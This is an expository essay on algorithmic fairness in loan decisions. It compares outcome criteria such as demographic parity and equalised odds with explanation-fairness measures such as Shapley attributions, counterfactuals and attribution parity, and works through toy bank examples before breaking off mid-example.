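# Can a Model Be Fair in Its Outcomes and Unfair in Its Explanations?

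## Outcome fairness criteria and model explanations

A bank may use a statistical model to decide who gets a loan. A simple model might compute a score from each applicant's income, education and sex, and the bank would lend to everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. Sex, like race, is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which decisions should not wrongly depend. To check whether the bank treats women fairly, an auditor can examine its decisions or the reasons it gives for them.

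Most research on fairness in machine learning concerns models' decisions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that this focus overlooks unfairness in how those decisions are explained. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The bank approves both, but one explanation counts debt heavily against the applicant, while the other counts income strongly in the applicant's favor. Comparing the approvals would not reveal this difference. Researchers call the missing property explanation fairness, but they use the term for at least four things: the same reasons, equally accurate explanations, equally difficult ways to reverse a refusal, or equally good written justifications.

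It helps to have a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose the bank computes

score = income in thousands of pounds + 4 × years of education after age sixteen + 6 if the applicant is a man

and lends at 60 or above. No sensible lender would write the last term down so openly, but it keeps the arithmetic visible.

### Fairness in the decisions

Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay. *Demographic parity* holds when the bank approves the same share of each group:

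$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Demographic parity requires a bank to approve the same share of each group. If it approves 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the gap is ten percentage points. The criterion is easy to compute, but a bank can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women would repay. The bank chooses 40 men carefully, 36 of whom would repay, and 40 women at random, 20 of whom would repay. Demographic parity holds exactly because the approval rates are equal. The criterion can also be too strict, because it rules out even a perfect predictor when one group repays more often.

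Hardt and colleagues proposed *equalised odds* instead, which compares people who have the same true result:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0$$

With $y=1$, this equates the true-positive rates (the share of would-be repayers who get a loan), and with $y=0$, it equates the false-positive rates (the share of would-be defaulters who get one). The bank that chose women by lot fails both conditions, because its true-positive rates are 72% for men and 40% for women, and its false-positive rates are 8% for men and 40% for women. In lending, nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so an auditor has to estimate part of $Y$.

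*Calibration* concerns the score $S$ and not the decision. In the form that Chouldechova (2017) uses in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, people with the same score must have the same chance of the result, whatever their group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b)$$

Calibration requires that if 80 of every 100 men who score 60 repay, 80 of every 100 women who score 60 do too. The toy model probably fails this test, because a woman who scores 60 has earned all 60 points through income and education, while a man has earned only 54 that way. Unless sex itself predicts repayment, the women at that score are more likely to repay.

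Calibrated scores can still produce unequal decisions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports results for an ordinary accuracy-maximising rule, using published statistics on FICO scores, the standard American credit scores. Among applicants whom the rule classed as creditworthy, 91% of white applicants repaid, compared with 79% of Black applicants. Chouldechova explains that such gaps arise because the groups' scores are distributed differently, so the people above a cut-off have a different mix of scores in each group.

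The group criteria conflict with one another when base rates differ, that is, when one group has the result more often than the other: Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that, short of perfect prediction, no score can then be calibrated within both groups and also give equal average scores to the groups' positives and to their negatives. Chouldechova derived a similar clash from the identity

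$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

in which $p$ is the base rate, PPV the share of positive predictions that prove right, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates, so that two groups with equal PPV and unequal $p$ cannot have both error rates equal.

An auditor can check all of these criteria from a table of each person's group, score or decision, and actual outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they don't depend on what the inputs mean or how the model combines them. Hardt and colleagues also proved that situations most people would judge differently can produce the same table.

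### The attribute flip test

With access to the model itself, an auditor can run an experiment. The *attribute flip test* consists of changing only the protected attribute in an input and checking whether the output changes. The model $f$ passes if, for every combination $x$ of the other inputs,

$$f(x, a) = f(x, b)$$

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, measure "causal discrimination" by the fraction of inputs for which changing only a protected attribute, such as gender, changes the decision. For example, a woman who earns £45,000 and has three years of education after sixteen scores 45 + 12 = 57, and the bank refuses her a loan. A man with the same income and education scores 63 and gets the loan. Changing gender changes the decision for everyone whose income and education add up to at least 54 points but less than 60. If 60 of 1,000 applicants fall in that band, the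 rate is 6%. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) reports that Verma and Rubin applied the same idea to loan data by generating, for each applicant, an otherwise identical applicant of the opposite gender.

The test detects differences in treatment that a comparison of group rates misses. Galhotra and colleagues describe a lender that approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% with the most savings from the other. The lender satisfies demographic parity because the approval rates are equal, but it applies a different rule to each group.

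The test also has a large gap, because a model that does not use sex as an input passes automatically, even if its other inputs reveal the applicant's sex. Hardt and colleagues cite these "redundant encodings" as the reason hiding the protected attribute does not work. The flipped applicant may also be an unrealistic comparison. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) gives the example of a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048 who complains of discrimination after a refusal. If being a woman has lowered her salary, the fair comparison may be with a man who earns more, but a bare flip leaves the salary unchanged. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) takes another approach to avoiding unrealistic copies. It uses a technique called optimal transport to match members of one group to similar members of the other, then lists the people whose decision differs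 from their match's. The list can reveal a harmed subgroup even when the model meets group criteria.

### Distributive and procedural justice

The distinction between fair outcomes and fair procedures is older than machine learning. Distributive justice concerns who receives what, and procedural justice concerns how the decision is made. Popoola and Sheppard trace the procedural idea to Thibaut and Walker's work in social psychology (1975) and to the philosopher John Rawls (1971). *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) summarises the version that Greenberg brought into the study of organisations in 1986, in which a fair procedure gives people a justification and a chance to voice concerns. Later writers add interactional justice, which *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) defines by whether people "were treated and represented fairly".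 Machine-learning researchers use the terms distributive and procedural fairness more narrowly. By distributive fairness they mean outcome fairness, and in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) count a model as procedurally fair when similar people from two groups receive similar explanations. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Xiang and Raji have objected that lawyers mean far more by procedure, including the rules and institutions around the algorithm. They have a point, since a bank could give men and women identical explanations and offer neither group an appeal. "Explanation fairness" is therefore a more accurate name for the narrower criterion.

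### Feature attributions

The toy model can be explained without a special method because its rule fits on one line. For a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, practitioners usually rely on a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after training instead of reading it off the model's structure. Such an explanation can describe the model incorrectly.

One common kind is the *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how much it moved the score. The best-known version comes from cooperative game theory, where the *Shapley value* divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it a standard tool under the name SHAP. The computation starts from the average score, as if nothing were known about the applicant. It then adds the inputs one at a time and records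 how far each moves the expected score. Since the size of a step can depend on what came before it, the method averages over all possible orders. With $F$ the set of inputs and $v(S)$ the expected score when only the inputs in $S$ are known, input $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

and the values sum to the score minus the average score:

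$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula simplifies to each input's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns £35,000 and has four years of education after sixteen, and half the applicants are men. The average score is then 35 + 16 + 3 = 54. For the woman who scored 57, income contributes +10, education −4 and sex −3, which add up to +3, the difference between her score and the average. Sex contributes −3 rather than −6 because she is compared with the average of all applicants, half of whom are men. A man would receive +3, so the difference between them is the six points found in the flip test. Her total is positive even though the bank refused her, because attributions measure distance from the average, which here is below the cut-off.

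When inputs interact, the credit each one receives depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a different model gives ten points to applicants who have both a high income and a degree, and nothing to anyone else. When an applicant with both is compared to someone with neither, the input added second is credited with all ten points. Averaging the two orders gives each input five.

Computing $v(S)$ requires choosing what to substitute for inputs that are "not known". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider this often the most consequential decision in the method. One option draws values from the population at large. Another draws them only from people who resemble the applicant in the known inputs. The two can disagree about whether sex contributed to a score, which matters to a fairness auditor. Imagine a bank whose model doesn't use sex and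 whose score is income in thousands, with women averaging 30, men 40, and equal numbers of each. For a woman who earns 45, the population-wide version gives income +10 and sex 0. The conditional version gives income +12.5 and sex −2.5, because knowing that she is a woman lowers the expected income. Both sets sum to 10. Lundberg and Lee define their values in the conditional way, then suggest treating the inputs as independent as a shortcut for computing them, which gives the population-wide answer.

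Attribution methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, computes its attributions from a *local surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the original model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the real applicant, and fits a simple model, usually linear with few terms, to the results. Formally, it picks the surrogate $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch with the original model $f$ under the closeness weights $\pi_x$, and $\Omega$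 penalises complexity. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the explanation. If the original model is strongly nonlinear even close to the applicant, no linear surrogate will fit well, although the misfit can be measured.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94% of the held-out texts, so it looked excellent judged by its outputs alone. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and had no bearing on religion.

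### Counterfactual explanations and written justifications

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The recipient gets something to act on or to dispute, and the bank need not disclose how its model works. To find one, a program searches for the altered input $x'$ that lies closest to the real input $x$ and brings the score to the target $y'$:

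$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The woman with 57 points could have reached the cut-off with £3,000 more income or one more year of education, and which of these changes counts as closer depends on how the distance $d$ weighs pounds against years. In an experiment on law-school grades, Wachter and colleagues looked for the changes that would bring a student with a prior grade average of 3.3 and an entrance-exam score of 28 up to an average prediction. With raw squared distances, the search returned a grade average of 5.3, far outside the normal range. After they scaled each input by its typical spread, it returned an exam score of 33.5 and an unchanged grade average.

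Both answers also changed the student's race from Black to white. Wachter and colleagues treat that as evidence that the prediction depended on race, but they warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They doubt that explanations of single decisions are the right way to find systematic bias, and they expect large-scale statistics to work better.

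*Written justifications* give reasons in ordinary sentences, as in a refusal letter. A loan officer or a language model may write them. They don't have to satisfy a sum property or come from a search procedure, so a justification can read well and have little to do with how the score was produced. Even an honest one depends on what the writer counts as a reason. Suppose the bank tells the woman with 57 points that her income was too low. The attribution contradicts this, since income counted most in her favour, but the counterfactual supports it, since another £3,000 of income would have got her the loan. The letter also doesn't mention the six points that a man would have had.

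## What it means to call the two criteria partially independent

The bank could rewrite its refusal letters without changing any decisions. It could also drop the six points for men and keep sending the same letters. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard make the general claim that outcome fairness and explanation fairness are "partially independent". They write that both depend on what the model has learned, but that "a model can satisfy one while violating the other".

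They describe a pipeline in which bias enters through historical data and then through the *proxies* a model learns to use, meaning inputs such as a postcode that partly reveal a protected attribute. Errors at these stages can affect both decisions and explanations. Other errors arise only in the explanation, when a post hoc method describes the model badly or a recipient misreads the result. Decisions also have their own later step, the choice of a cut-off. Because of the shared early stages, the two kinds of fairness should tend to go together, with exceptions arising from the separate later steps.

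### Explanation fairness as conditional invariance

Popoola and Sheppard count explanations as fair when

$$P(E \in K \mid R=r, A=a) = P(E \in K \mid R=r, A=b)$$

whichever groups $a$ and $b$ are compared, and whatever $K$ and $r$ are. Here $E$ is the explanation a person receives and $A$ is the protected attribute. $K$ is any set of possible explanations, such as all those that count income against the applicant. $R$ holds the task-relevant features, which Popoola and Sheppard take to be everything except the protected attribute and its proxies, and $r$ is one particular combination of their values. So among people who are alike in the relevant features, the distribution of explanations must not depend on the group. They call this *conditional invariance*.

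The toy bank fails because sex counts −3 for every woman and +3 for every man, even when a woman and a man have the same income and education.

The definition compares distributions because people who share the relevant features can still differ in other inputs. Suppose the bank drops sex from its formula and instead deducts five points for living in a certain postcode. Among applicants with the same income and education, 40% of the women and 10% of the men live there. The new formula passes the attribute flip test, but these women are four times as likely as the men to receive an explanation that lists their postcode as lowering their score. Before calculating anything, the auditor has to class postcode as either a proxy or a relevant feature. The formula violates conditional invariance if postcode is classed as a proxy, but if it is classed as relevant, the auditor compares only people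 with the same postcode and finds no violation.

Conditional invariance requires explanations to be equal across groups, but it does not require them to be true. A bank that tells every applicant "we considered your application carefully" satisfies the definition whatever its model does, because a constant message has the same distribution in every group.

### Logical, statistical and causal independence

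"Independent" can mean three different things here, and Popoola and Sheppard use the word without separating them.

Two criteria are *logically independent* if neither implies the other. A counterexample to each implication proves independence, and a proof of either implication disproves it. In the table, the outcome criterion is demographic parity and the explanation criterion is conditional invariance. The relevant features are income and education, and the explanations are population-wide Shapley values.

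| | Outcomes fair | Outcomes unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanations fair** | The bank ignores sex, and men and women have the same incomes and education. | The bank ignores sex, but the men earn more, so it approves more of them. |
| **Explanations unfair** | Men get six extra points, but the women earn £6,000 more, so approval rates match. | Men get six extra points, and men and women have the same incomes and education. |

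The top-right and bottom-left banks each meet one criterion but not the other, so these two criteria are logically independent, though some other pairs are not. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove that if attributions have the same distribution across two whole groups, the scores do too, and demographic parity follows. Under that unconditional standard, the top-right bank moves down a row because its men have higher income attributions on average, and no other bank can fill the empty cell.

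Counterexamples show only what is possible. *Statistical independence* means that, across many models, the score on one criterion carries no information about the score on the other. To test it, a researcher would train a large and varied collection of models, measure both gaps in each, and look for a relation. A clear relation would refute independence for that collection. Finding none would support independence, but only for similar models.

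Popoola and Sheppard call the two kinds of fairness "genuinely independent", citing experiments by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, reporting that the two coincide in many cases and sometimes conflict. They matched similar people from two groups, compared the attributions, and called a model's process fair if a statistical test found no significant difference. For each of nine datasets, they built one model with a fair process and one with an unfair process. Seven of the nine models with a fair process also met their threshold for fair outcomes, a demographic-parity gap below ten percentage points, while none of the nine with an unfair process did.

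Part of that apparently strong association comes from how the models were constructed. Wang and colleagues trained the fair models only on features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, which also tends to even out approval rates. On two datasets, they trained the unfair model to widen the demographic-parity gap. The association also depends on the outcome criterion. Two of the models with unfair explanations pass under equalised odds with the same threshold, one trained on Adult, a set of income records, and the other on a resampled version of German, a small set of credit records. These experiments therefore confirm that mixed cases exist, but we cannot use them to estimate how common such cases are.

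*Causal independence* would mean that changing one property leaves the other where it was. A researcher tests it by intervening on a model, and a consistent side effect refutes it. Much depends on where the intervention happens. Suppose the toy bank keeps its formula but lends to women at 54 points and to men at 60. Everyone now needs 54 points from income and education, so flipping an applicant's sex no longer changes any decision. The attributions of the score have not moved, and sex still counts −3 for every woman. (If the bank explained each applicant's distance from the cut-off instead of the score, the difference would vanish, so an auditor needs to know which quantity the bank is explaining.)

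Interventions on the model itself are harder to limit to one criterion. In their 2025 follow-up, Wang and colleagues took simple linear classifiers trained on data that favoured one group and set the weight on the protected attribute by hand. As they increased the weight in favour of the same group, explanations and outcomes both became less fair. As they increased it in the other direction, explanations again became steadily less fair, while the demographic-parity gap first shrank and then widened. The two criteria are therefore not causally independent in this setting. A correlation could hide this dependence, because the explanation and outcome gaps rise together over one range of weights and move in opposite directions over another. The pooled models might show almost no linear correlation between the gaps, even though a single weight controls both.

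Researchers who train models for both kinds of fairness disagree about how separable the two are. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) penalize outcome unfairness and unequal attributions separately, each with its own weight, which makes sense only if reducing one gap does not reliably reduce the other. In *Fairness and Explainability*, Zhao, Wang and Derr (2022) began with two penalties but merged them because they found that reducing the gap in explanation quality also made predictions fairer. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard credit Zhao and colleagues with the view that reducing one bias is "independent of and complementary to" reducing the other. Zhao and colleagues do use the word "complementary" themselves, but their finding counts against causal independence.

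On the evidence so far, most pairs of criteria are partially independent, meaning that a result on one should change what an auditor expects of the other without settling it. How much it should change depends on which kind of explanation fairness is at stake. An auditor could learn nothing about a bank's explanations from its good record on approvals if the criteria were independent in all three senses, and could skip one of the tests if each criterion implied the other.

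### Four meanings of explanation fairness

*Attribution parity* requires that feature attributions not differ by group, either across whole groups or between matched people. It is meant to describe the model itself, since Wang and colleagues define procedural fairness by the model's internal logic and use attributions as a proxy for that logic. The choice of attribution method can affect the result, as when the two ways of computing Shapley values gave different answers about whether sex contributed to a score. Wang and colleagues compared three attribution methods in 2024 and found almost perfect agreement, but they used linear classifiers, on which such methods have little room to differ.

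*Explanation quality parity* requires that explanations be equally faithful to the model and equally stable for each group. It is a property of an explanation method applied to a particular model. Zhao and colleagues describe an employer whose model hires from two groups at the same rate but whose decisions are explained better for one of them. They treat the gap as a sign that the model itself discriminates. Wang and colleagues object that the gap concerns the fairness of the explanations, not of the process behind the predictions. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, since a method can explain a neutral model badly for a group with few members.

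*Recourse parity* requires that approval be equally hard to obtain for the refused people in each group. Whether it holds depends on the model and the people who apply, not on any explanation the bank gives. Conditional invariance does not guarantee it. A bank that ignores sex gives the same advice to any man and woman with the same income and education, but if the women it refuses earn less than the men it refuses, those women must raise their income by more, on average, to be approved.

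*Justification parity* is a property of the text: it requires that the written reasons for the same decision are equally full, clear and respectful for each group. Popoola and Sheppard contrast telling an applicant that a credit score is insufficient with explaining that another 50 points would change the decision. Both explanations can be true of the same refusal. If women tended to get the first and men the second, no measurement of the model would detect the difference.

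How independent the two criteria are depends on what we mean by a fair explanation. Attribution parity is most closely tied to outcomes, because attributions come from the same function that produces the scores. The effort recourse requires also depends on that function. But explanation quality can change when only the explanation method changes, and a letter explaining a decision can change when only its wording does. It would be surprising if fair outcomes guaranteed fairness in either of these last two senses.

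### Whether an explanation reveals unfairness

All four meanings compare what one group receives with what another receives. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, ask something else: whether an explanation gives a correct picture of how fair the model is. They call an explanation *fairness-preserving* if it neither raises a false alarm about a fair model nor makes an unfair one look harmless. For a surrogate $E_f$ that imitates a model $f$, and a measure of group unfairness $\mathcal{M}$ such as the demographic-parity gap, they require

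$$|\mathcal{M}(f(x)) - \mathcal{M}(E_f(x))| \le \epsilon$$

where $x$ stands for the inputs on which both are run and $\epsilon$ for a small tolerance. Replacing the model's predictions with the surrogate's should leave the measured unfairness about the same. A second version applies the attribute flip test: if changing a person's group changes the model's output, the explanation should change to match.

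In an example from Dai and colleagues, a model gives a positive prediction to members of a minority group, 27% of the population, when a feature exceeds 6, and to members of the majority when it exceeds 5. LIME, the local-surrogate method, draws one boundary for everyone, close to 5. A minority member with a value of 5.5 therefore gets a negative prediction from the model but a positive one from the surrogate. This mismatch arises because LIME fits a simple rule to data in which most people belong to the majority, and Dai and colleagues point out that it doesn't require anyone to design the explanation to deceive.

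This requirement can conflict with equal explanations. A truthful attribution of the toy bank's scores shows that sex counts against women and in favour of men. That difference violates attribution parity, but Dai and colleagues would want an auditor to see it. A method that reported zero attribution to sex for everyone would bring the explanations closer to parity by hiding the unfairness. Unequal explanations of an unfair model may therefore be a sign that the explanation method works, and the remedy is to change the model.

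*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) adapts Shapley values from explaining a model's accuracy to explaining its unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard cite it for a finding that minority patients receive less faithful and less stable explanations. That claim needs support from elsewhere, because it concerns the quality of explanations, which is a different subject from the paper's method.

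### A separate field or a stricter criterion

Popoola and Sheppard take the stronger view, arguing that explanation fairness should be "a distinct field". They criticize earlier surveys for reducing it to either outcome fairness or explanation quality. Mougan and colleagues see it as a stricter form of outcome fairness. They argue that equal outcomes are necessary for equal treatment but not sufficient, because differences in the reasons can cancel out when added together.

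If explanation fairness is the stricter criterion, any model that fails demographic parity also fails explanation fairness, so an auditor needs to examine explanations only for the models that pass demographic parity. If the two criteria are separate, the auditor has to check both every time. Mougan and colleagues have a proof that explanation fairness is stricter, but it relies on Shapley values summing to the score minus a constant. Recourse costs, measures of explanation quality and refusal letters have no such sum, so the proof does not extend to them.

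## Giving both groups the same reasons: definitions and proofs

Feature attributions add up to the score, so we can prove how attribution parity relates to fair outcomes. Researchers have proposed at least three similar-sounding measures of attribution parity, but a model can satisfy one and fail another. A bank can satisfy one of them even if the only women it lends to are those who will default.

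### Three measures of attribution parity

Mougan and colleagues call their criterion *Equal Treatment*. Write $\phi(X)$ for the whole list of attributions an applicant receives, one number per input. Equal Treatment holds when this list is statistically independent of the protected attribute:

$$P(\phi(X) \in K \mid A=a) = P(\phi(X) \in K \mid A=b) \quad \text{for every set } K \text{ of possible lists}$$

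This is the unconditional form of attribution parity.

The whole list of attributions has to be independent of group, not just each attribution separately. Mougan and colleagues show why with a score that equals one coin flip minus another, where each flip counts as 0 or 1. People whose flips match form one group, and people whose flips differ form the other. Neither flip alone predicts a person's group, so each attribution has the same distribution in both groups. But everyone in the first group scores 0, while everyone in the second scores 1 or −1. An auditor who compared attributions one input at a time would miss this difference.

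To test for Equal Treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second model, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", to guess each person's group from their attributions. They use a third of the data to train the original model, a third to train the inspector and a third to measure the inspector's AUC. The AUC is the probability that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so random guessing gives 0.5. Under Equal Treatment, every inspector has a true AUC of 0.5. An AUC reliably above 0.5 therefore refutes Equal Treatment, but an AUC of 0.5 does not establish it, because a different inspector might score higher.

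Wang and colleagues designed their measure, *GPF_FAE* (group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations), to compare similar people. They pick 50 people at random from one group and find each one's nearest neighbour in the other group. They then do the same in reverse, which gives 100 pairs. They compute everyone's attributions, normally with SHAP, and compare the two sets of 100 lists by their *maximum mean discrepancy*:

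$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(\phi,\phi')] + E[k(\psi,\psi')] - 2E[k(\phi,\psi)]$$

Here $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are random lists from one set, and $\psi$ and $\psi'$ are random lists from the other. The function $k$ measures how similar two lists are. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The discrepancy is zero when lists are as similar across the two sets as they are within them.

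Wang and colleagues then run a permutation test. They shuffle the group labels many times and recompute the discrepancy after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. They report this p-value as GPF_FAE and call a model procedurally unfair if the value is 0.05 or less, so high values are good. Popoola and Sheppard's survey defines GPF_FAE as the discrepancy itself, so low values are good. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which definition each paper uses.

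The third measure is *Explanation Difference*, or EDiff, from Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*. They compare each person with a copy who differs only in the protected attribute, which avoids having to find a similar person. For each input, they take the absolute difference between the two attributions, average it over all $n$ people, and add up the averages:

$$\text{EDiff} = \sum_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j(x_k,a) - \phi_j(x_k,b)\bigr|$$

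For the toy bank that gives men six extra points, EDiff is 6, because flipping sex changes its attribution from −3 to +3 and doesn't change the others. EDiff is in the same units as the score, so doubling every score would double EDiff, and only zero means the same thing on every scale.

### GPF_FAE is a p-value and not an effect size

In their 2025 follow-up, Wang and colleagues write that the closer GPF_FAE is to 1.0, the fairer the decision process. But a p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if the groups were alike, so it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. Suppose men's and women's average attributions for income differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 people in each group, a standard test will typically give a p-value of about 0.48, which looks reassuring. With 10,000 in each group, the same difference will give a p-value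 far below one in a billion.

Wang and colleagues' own checks show this dependence. When they raised the number of pairs from 10 to 500 for models they had built to be unfair, GPF_FAE fell until it stabilised, although the models had not changed. The quality of the matches matters too. A model built to be fair on the German credit records scored 0.525 when they looked for matches among 200 people and 0.708 among 1,000. They treat this as a limitation of small datasets and recommend matching from at least 1,000 people.

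They also have supporting evidence. With the dataset and the number of pairs fixed, GPF_FAE fell as they gradually increased a logistic regression's weight on the protected attribute. An auditor can therefore use it to rank models tested under the same conditions, but it is a poor basis for comparing models across datasets or for deciding whether a difference is large enough to matter.

Wang and colleagues report p-values near 1.0 for most of their fair models, which is odd because an ordinary test of two groups that are truly alike is equally likely to give any p-value between 0 and 1. The matching probably explains the high values. If a model is fair, well-matched people have almost identical attributions, so the two sets are more alike than any random reshuffling would make them. A standard permutation test ignores the pairing. If Wang and colleagues used one, it could miss a small but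 real difference because the shuffles create larger differences by chance. Swapping labels only within pairs would be a more sensitive test.

There is a case for significance tests. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors rely too much on single estimates, which are so noisy in small groups that they raise false alarms. That is a reason to report a p-value next to the size of the gap, not instead of it. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) keeps the two apart in this way, and it points out that a model can compare well with its rivals and still show a statistically significant disparity. Wang and colleagues already have a suitable measure of size. They could not train a model directly on GPF_FAE, because it is not differentiable, so in their follow-up they used the average distance between the attributions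 of matched people:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GPF} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl\|\phi^{(i)}_1 - \phi^{(i)}_2\bigr\|_1$$

Here $\phi^{(i)}_1$ and $\phi^{(i)}_2$ are the attributions of the two people in pair $i$, and $k$ is the number of pairs. More data makes this average more precise without pushing it towards 0 or 1.

### A bank that scores men on income and women on education

Germino and colleagues imagine two approved applicants, a man whose income counts for more than his education and a woman for whom it is the other way round. An extreme version of this pattern satisfies all the group criteria exactly. Let $i$ be an applicant's income and $e$ their education, both measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The bank uses

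$$f = \begin{cases} i & \text{for a man} \\ e & \text{for a woman} \end{cases}$$

and lends to anyone who scores 0 or more. Income and education are independent standard normal variables among men and among women. Applicants repay if $i + e$ is above zero, so income and education matter equally for repayment, and sex doesn't matter at all.

Swapping the words "income" and "education" turns the description of the men into the description of the women. Scores and repayment therefore have the same joint distribution in both groups, so anything an auditor can compute from them is also the same. The bank approves 50% of each group, so demographic parity holds. In each group it approves 75% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would not, so equalised odds holds too. Calibration also holds. For example, 84% of the men who score 1 would repay, as would 84% of the women who do. *Shapley meets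 Rawls* (2026) sorts group criteria into three families, independence, separation and sufficiency, and this bank satisfies all three. The impossibility result of Kleinberg and colleagues does not apply, because both groups have the same repayment rate of 50%.

To find the Shapley values, suppose that half the applicants are men and consider one of them. Before we know anything about him, his expected score is 0. If we learn his income first, the expected score becomes $i/2$, since there is an even chance that he is a man who will score $i$ and an even chance that he is a woman, whose expected score is 0. Continuing in this way for all six possible orders gives:

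| Order in which we learn the inputs | Income | Education | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, education, sex | $i/2$ | $e/2$ | $(i-e)/2$ |
| income, sex, education | $i/2$ | 0 | $i/2$ |
| education, income, sex | $i/2$ | $e/2$ | $(i-e)/2$ |
| education, sex, income | $i$ | $e/2$ | $-e/2$ |
| sex, income, education | $i$ | 0 | 0 |
| sex, education, income | $i$ | 0 | 0 |
| Average | $0.75i$ | $0.25e$ | $(i-e)/4$ |

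The averages add up to $i$, his score. For a woman, income and education swap roles, so income gets $0.25i$, education gets $0.75e$ and sex gets $(e-i)/4$, which add up to $e$, her score. Education gets some credit in the man's explanation even though it has no effect on his score, because in half of the orders we learn his education before we know he is a man.

A man and a woman who both have $i = e = 1$ each score 1 and get a loan, and sex has an attribution of zero for both. But the man's explanation gives 0.75 to income and 0.25 to education, while the woman's gives 0.25 to income and 0.75 to education. An auditor who looked only at the attribution of sex would find nothing wrong with either explanation. Averaging that attribution over all the men or all the women would not reveal the difference, because both averages are zero.

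Mougan and colleagues prove that if a model is linear and its inputs are independent, the attribution of the protected attribute is zero for everyone exactly when demographic parity holds, and exactly when Equal Treatment holds. This result doesn't cover the income-and-education bank, whose score is not linear because which input counts depends on sex. Dependent inputs alone can also make the result fail. In Mougan and colleagues' counterexample, the model uses an input that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is that input squared. The attribution of the protected attribute is always zero, but one group's inputs are −1 and 1 and the other's are −2 and 2, so their scores differ.

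The attribute flip test exposes the income-and-education bank, though not at $i = e = 1$. A man with an income of 2 and an education of −1 scores 2 and gets the loan, while a woman with the same income and education scores −1 and does not. His attributions are 1.5 for income, −0.25 for education and 0.75 for sex, and hers are 0.5, −0.75 and −0.75. A flip changes the decision whenever income and education fall on opposite sides of the average, which is true of half of all applicants. The bank therefore has a causal discrimination rate of 50% by Galhotra and colleagues' measure, even though its group statistics are perfect.

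All three measures of attribution parity should detect the difference. EDiff does, with a value of about 1.36. GPF_FAE will too if there are enough pairs, because men's attributions for income are three times as spread out as women's. The model also violates Equal Treatment for this reason, but the inspector could miss it. Mougan and colleagues use logistic regression for their inspectors, which adds up the attributions with fixed weights. Both groups' attributions are symmetric around zero here, so any weighted sum ranks a random man above a random woman half the time, which gives an AUC of 0.5. A better inspector would predict "man" whenever the attribution for income is further from zero than the attribution for education, and it would be right about 80% of the time.

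### The same reasons with different approval rates

The earlier example of the bank whose score is income in thousands of pounds also shows the opposite mismatch. Women average 30 and men 40. Suppose incomes in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the bank lends at 35 or above. It approves 69% of men and 31% of women, so demographic parity fails by 38 percentage points.

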